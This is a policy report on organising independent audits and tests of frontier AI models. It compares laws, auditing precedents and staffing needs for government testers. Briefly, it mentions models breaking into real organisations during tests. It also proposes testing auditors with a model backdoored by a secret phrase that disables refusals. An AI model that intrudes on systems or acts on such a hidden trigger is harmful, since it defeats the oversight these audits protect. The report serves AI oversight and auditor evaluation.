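| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's safety duties | The law has rules on reporting and publishing the results | Fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations | Law in force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
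| California SB 813 (enacted) | Auditors who want state designation | Voluntary risk assessments, using methods the auditor submits to the state | The state sees the auditor's methods and funding, not necessarily its findings | Auditor can lose its designation; none for companies that hire nobody | In force 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | AI auditors | Creates a registry with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity | No audit required | None for companies that hire nobody | Signed 9 September 2026 |
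| New York RAISE Act (enacted) | Large frontier developers | No annual audit; developers publish a framework | No audit report | None for going without an audit | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories with the most capable models | Independent tests of a model's risks, with two exceptions | EU AI Office | None in the code; fines possible under the AI Act | Developers' duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
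| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (proposed) | Large and very large developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Public and state attorneys general see a redacted copy; federal officials' access is unclear | Up to $1 million per violation per day | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the developer qualifies, if later |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (proposed) | Very large developers | Adequacy: whether benefits outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk | Under Secretary sees the full report; public sees a redacted copy | Up to $1 million per violation per day for obstruction or missed duties; no set fine for ignoring advice | One year after the first suitable licence, or 90 days after the developer qualifies, if later |
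| White House accord (voluntary) | Signatories | Left to the company | Left to the company | None | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

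## Public testers, contractors and licensed auditors compared

Governments can organise outside checks on frontier models in four ways. A government agency can test the models itself, as UK AISI does, or hire contractors, as the EU AI Office did with its safety tender. It can license private auditors for developers to hire, as the FRONTIER Act would. It can also let companies choose their auditors voluntarily, as the White House accord does.

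| | Agency tests models itself | Agency hires contractors | Developers engage licensed auditors | Companies choose auditors voluntarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Strong with a legal power, otherwise negotiated | Same as the agency's, if the developer accepts the contractor | Strong if the law grants it | Whatever the developer offers |
| Expertise | Good where the agency can recruit, thin elsewhere | Strong in narrow fields | Potentially strong, but uneven | Ranges from excellent to superficial |
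| Capacity | Limited by budget and fixed staff | Flexible once a contract is in place | Potentially the largest, because developers pay | Limited by the few organisations available |
| Independence from developers | Strong | Medium, since contractors may also work for developers | Medium to weak, since the developer chooses and pays | Usually weak |
| Secrecy | Best for state secrets | Good with vetted staff and secure premises | Poor for state secrets, fair for company secrets | Poor for state secrets, good for company secrets |
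| Public accountability | Strong on paper, weaker if politicians block publication | Medium, since the agency answers for the work | Medium, since auditors can lose their licence | Weak |

Access to AI systems depends more on the law than on who does the testing. A licensing law can give private auditors access rights similar to the European Commission's, whereas a developer can withdraw any access it grants voluntarily.

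Licensed auditors could grow fastest because developers' fees would pay for them, but all four arrangements draw on the same small pool of people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety.

An agency can share a test based on intelligence with a contractor whose staff have security clearances, but would be much more reluctant to share it with a firm that the developer hired. Developers may prefer to choose a single auditor themselves, because each additional organisation that handles their secrets could leak them.

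Legislators can question an agency's director about a missed danger, but only if they learn what the agency found. A licensed auditor answers to the body that can revoke its licence. A voluntary auditor mainly risks its reputation, and that risk is small if the client keeps the report private.

### How Stein and colleagues choose an auditor

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, offer a method for deciding which audits a government should do itself. They compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, in fields ranging from aircraft to radio devices. They divide every audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. A government then works through three steps:

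1. **Criticality.** Officials ask how much harm the product could do to outsiders, how uncertain that risk is, how costly it is to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. If these are high, the audit needs a public body or an auditor appointed by one.
2. **Efficiency.** They ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them most easily. A large volume of audits favours private firms, provided the auditors don't need sensitive information.
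3. **Suitable auditors.** They match the auditor to the answers. An audit that needs independence above all goes to the agency or its appointee, while a routine one can go to a firm that the company selects.

American officials take part in all three parts of an aircraft audit. Radio devices are far more common and less dangerous than aircraft, so private bodies collect and judge the evidence about them, and officials check those bodies.

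An agency that wants to know whether a model could help a known group make a toxin should run the test itself or appoint an expert to do it, because the possible harm is great, the test takes rare skills, and the questions are secret. A private auditor under public supervision can check whether a developer followed its own release procedure, since firms already do similar audits in other industries.

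Stein and colleagues similarly want public bodies directly involved in critical-risk tests that require access to a model's internals. They would leave audits of company governance, most security audits and simple tests through an API to a supervised private market. The exception for some security audits matters because examining how a foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights can teach the auditor how to steal them.

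The method has two weaknesses. It is based on what governments do, and the researchers did not measure whether the nine regimes prevented harm. It also depends heavily on a disputed judgement about how dangerous AI is. The researchers used a scale from 1 to 3 and averaged the scores over all the conditions they considered, which gave accounting 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. In 2024 they thought advanced AI could fall anywhere between 1.7 and 2.86. Models have since broken into real organisations during tests, which supports a score towards the top of that range.

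### Financial audit before and after the PCAOB

Before 2002, American accounting firms largely reviewed each other's work. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. If Andersen had lost Enron as a client over a critical audit, it would have lost both fees. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

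PCAOB inspectors examine how a firm trains and pays its people, and they review some of its audits. They review 50 to 60 a year at each of the four largest firms, choosing them by risk rather than at random, according to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*. The inspectors record a "Part I.A deficiency" if the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion.

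Such deficiencies are common. The Big Four's deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*. The PCAOB reported a rate of 39% among all the firms it inspected in 2024. So even experienced auditors with a detailed rulebook often sign opinions they have not properly supported, at least in the riskier audits that inspectors select.

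The Big Four's rate then fell to 8% in the 2025 inspections, while two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%, according to Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions this improvement. Ernst & Young's rate, for example, fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The firms may have improved, but the PCAOB also changed its leadership in 2025 and took fewer enforcement actions, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. The rate would also fall if inspectors chose easier audits or became more lenient, and outsiders cannot easily tell these explanations apart.

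The comparison with AI fails mainly because timing and standards differ. The PCAOB can usefully inspect a financial audit a year later, but by then an AI model may be obsolete or may already have caused harm. Accounting rules are also fairly settled, while AI auditors have no equally detailed standard for deciding whether a model was safe enough.

### Resident bank examiners

Bank supervisors keep examiners inside the largest banks all year, so the examiners can notice a change in lending before it appears in the accounts. This takes a lot of staff. In figures that Stein and colleagues reproduce, monitors make up 93% of all monitors and lawyers at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, compared with 3% at the Federal Trade Commission, which mostly acts against companies it suspects of breaking the law.

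These figures describe how the agencies work but don't measure how well they do it. Examiners who see the same bankers every day may become reluctant to challenge them, so an AI agency should rotate any staff it places inside a developer.

Banks have to keep loan and account records that examiners can read, whereas AI testers often have to create their evidence by experiment. Bank supervisors can also order a bank to change its conduct, but CAISI and UK AISI have no such power over developers.

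### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers certify parts on its behalf. It delegated more of this work over time, and Boeing itself eventually certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts, according to Brundage and colleagues. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA perceived "undue pressure" from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Congress limited self-certification in 2020.

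Stein and colleagues nevertheless place aviation among the regimes with the most public involvement. Using a 2021 source, they estimate that about 1,800 FAA staff do auditing work. An agency can evidently have many employees and formal responsibility for a product and still leave most of the checking to the manufacturer.

Licensed AI auditors would not be the developer's employees, so they should face less pressure from its managers than an aircraft maker's employees face when they check its designs for a regulator. That aviation arrangement is more like a government relying on AI developers' own system cards. A crash also drives away an aircraft maker's customers, but an AI developer may keep its customers after a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital. Aircraft designs change much more slowly than frontier models, so old test results stay useful for longer.

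### FedRAMP's paid assessors

FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, is the closest precedent for licensed AI auditors. Recognised outside firms assess a product's security, and the government decides whether to authorise it. The vendor hires and pays the assessor.

ProPublica found that FedRAMP authorised GCC High, a Microsoft product for sensitive government data, despite years of concerns about its security. Two assessors had recommended it, but the government's own evaluators had serious doubts by late 2024. The agency responsible for FedRAMP told ProPublica that the programme now has stronger oversight.

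In this case the government had staff who could see a problem, but their expertise did not keep the product out. An AI agency therefore needs staff who can find faults in an assessment, and the authority and will to reject it.

FedRAMP is a weaker guide for auditing the risk that AI will be misused. Its assessors compare a product with a list of known security controls, while AI auditors also have to look for dangers nobody has listed. Under FedRAMP, the government is also the customer, so it can protect its data by refusing to buy a product, but refusing to buy an AI model would not stop criminals from misusing it.

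### How many testers an agency needs

Suppose five developers each release four important models a year, and the agency tests each model for three kinds of risk. If each test takes 40 person-days, the year's work is 5 × 4 × 3 × 40, or 2,400 person-days. At 220 working days a year, that is about 11 full-time staff. Testing one release takes 120 person-days, so the agency needs about six people at once to finish within 30 days, 21 of them working days.

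| Assumption | Person-days a year | Full-time testers | Testers needed at once for one release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2,400 | 11 | 6 |
| Eight releases a year from each developer | 4,800 | 22 | 6 |
| Deeper access, with 120 person-days per risk | 7,200 | 33 | 17 |
| Both changes | 14,400 | 65 | 17 |

Deeper access adds work because someone has to fine-tune the model, read the logs and interview staff. The agency also needs more people at once, which is harder to manage than needing more over the whole year.

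Releases may also coincide. If the 20 releases in the starting case came at random times, three or more 30-day windows would overlap about 23% of the time. The agency would then need at least 17 testers but have only 11. Developers watch each other's launches, so the real overlap could easily be worse. Agencies therefore have a good reason to keep contractors available for busy periods, even if their own testers can handle an average month.

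The calculation leaves out managers, new tests, research and incidents. UK AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, could cover the starting case comfortably. The EU AI Office's roughly three dozen specialists could do so only by neglecting much of their supervisory work.

Stein and colleagues expect a large jurisdiction to need hundreds of people if AI proves as critical as aviation or nuclear power. They scaled other regulators' staff numbers to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue, the estimated US figure for 2024. This gave 100–200 people based on medical device regulation, 600–900 based on aviation and 1,250–2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The nuclear estimate is fragile because it is scaled up from only 36 officials in a market worth about $500 million.

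They also estimated the work directly. If the risks are high, they expect expert red teaming of one model to occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. Twenty releases would require between 18 and 182 full-time staff. Because this range is so wide, an agency should record how long its own tests take before planning its staffing for the next five years.

### The case for public testers

Officials with security clearances can base a test on intelligence about a real group without revealing it to the developer or a commercial auditor. If the law allows it, they can then order the developer to act. They also have no commercial client that might take its business elsewhere after a bad result.

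Supporters of private auditing can reply that most tests need no classified information, and that few agencies have legal powers over models. Public testers also have political superiors, and Brundage and colleagues argue that spreading authority among private auditors makes politically motivated investigations less likely. The American government's dispute with Anthropic and its interventions at CAISI give that argument some weight. The risk of political interference is a good reason to have outsiders repeat an agency's unclassified tests, but it is not a reason to think they could replace the classified ones.

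### The case for licensed auditors

A private firm can offer a virologist a market salary next week, while an agency may have to wait for its next budget. Several firms would also use different methods, so one might notice a danger that another missed. Private AI auditing might grow into a very large market, as product testing has. The safety mark of UL, an American testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues.

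UL had many decades to develop its methods, though, and AI auditors may have only a few years. If every new firm recruits from the same few hundred people, higher pay will mostly move them between employers until training programmes produce more.

Competition can also reward leniency if developers choose their auditors, and the market may not stay competitive. The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of American market capitalisation, and a few large organisations dominate product testing.

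An agency could keep most of the benefits by assigning licensed auditors to developers itself. Auditing firms would then compete to impress the agency. It could occasionally give the same model to two firms and compare their findings to learn whether their methods differ.

### A body that audits the auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants minimum qualifications for assessors under the White House accord and independent reviews of their work. Her company sells accredited assessments, so it would probably benefit from such rules, but the accord does not specify what qualifications assessors need.

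Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors, and government would have the final say over its standards. As a non-profit, it could pay its staff more than a public agency could. Several governments could appoint board members, and many of the members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to prevent any one government or industry from controlling the body.

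The body's most useful power would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could also give auditors a model with a planted flaw, such as a secret phrase that switches off its refusals. This test measures skill more directly than a review of paperwork, but it needs enough trials to be precise. An auditor who found 8 of 10 planted flaws might have a true detection rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

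Inspectors can check old work only if the auditor kept good records. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without independent verification and records made at the time, oversight begins too late. Auditors should therefore have to preserve transcripts, settings and the reasons for their decisions, even if those records stay on the developer's premises.

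The proposal has practical problems. A new body would recruit from the same small pool as the agency and the auditors, and it would also hold developers' secrets. If five developers were each audited once a year, it would have five audits a year to inspect, too few to calculate meaningful failure rates like the PCAOB's. Its approach could also change with its leadership. In 2026 the PCAOB's new chairman supported reassessing its inspection programme and asked which parts of a delayed quality-control standard were unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

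A separate body makes sense once many firms are auditing many developers. Until then, a small unit in the agency could do the same job at lower cost. It should report to the legislature as well as to the agency's director, because the director may not want to hear that the agency chose a bad contractor.

### A mixed design

The precedents support dividing the work so that the agency does enough testing to judge everyone else's. Similarly, in food safety, farmers test raw milk, factories test it again when it arrives, and officials take random samples, so one careless tester is less likely to let contaminated milk through.

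The agency should keep the work that requires state secrets or public authority. That means writing threat models based on intelligence, setting thresholds, running classified tests and deciding what to do about the results. It should also choose its contractors, judge their evidence and repeat some of their tests. It should keep at least one complete area of testing in-house, so that its staff practise elicitation and read transcripts themselves.

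Contractors can build simulated networks and unclassified question sets, run studies with human participants and supply extra red teamers when several releases happen at once. Licensed auditors are better suited to yearly checks of a developer's procedures, records and ordinary security controls. The agency should assign these auditors where the law allows and receive their full reports directly. Voluntary auditors can try new methods and kinds of access that no law yet requires, but the agency should not accept their work in place of a required audit.

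In the starting case, the agency might do all 20 cyber tests itself, which would take 800 person-days. Contractors would do the other 40 tests, in two risk areas, and the agency would spend another 400 person-days repeating ten of them. The agency's 1,200 person-days would require between five and six full-time testers, or 11 if they spent half their time on threat models, new tests and supervision. The contractors would need about seven testers.

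If 4 of the contractors' 40 tests were badly flawed, repeating 10 at random would give the agency a 70% chance of picking at least one flawed test. Repeating only 4 would give it a 36% chance. The agency can improve its odds by choosing some tests by risk, as PCAOB inspectors do, but it should choose others at random so that contractors cannot predict which ones it will check.

An agency that relies on contractors should watch for signs that it can no longer check their work:

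- Nobody on its staff has run a complete evaluation in the past year.
- Its staff cannot repeat a contractor's result from the recorded settings, or explain why theirs differs.
- Contractors write the threat models, thresholds or specifications for their own next contracts.
- The agency accepts every report without asking for failed runs or a further test.
- Only one firm can operate the tests that the agency paid for.
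- When a contractor and a developer disagree, officials cannot say what evidence would settle the matter.

If several of these signs appear, the agency should take back one area of testing from its contractors before it renews their contracts, while it still has a few experienced testers who can train the others.
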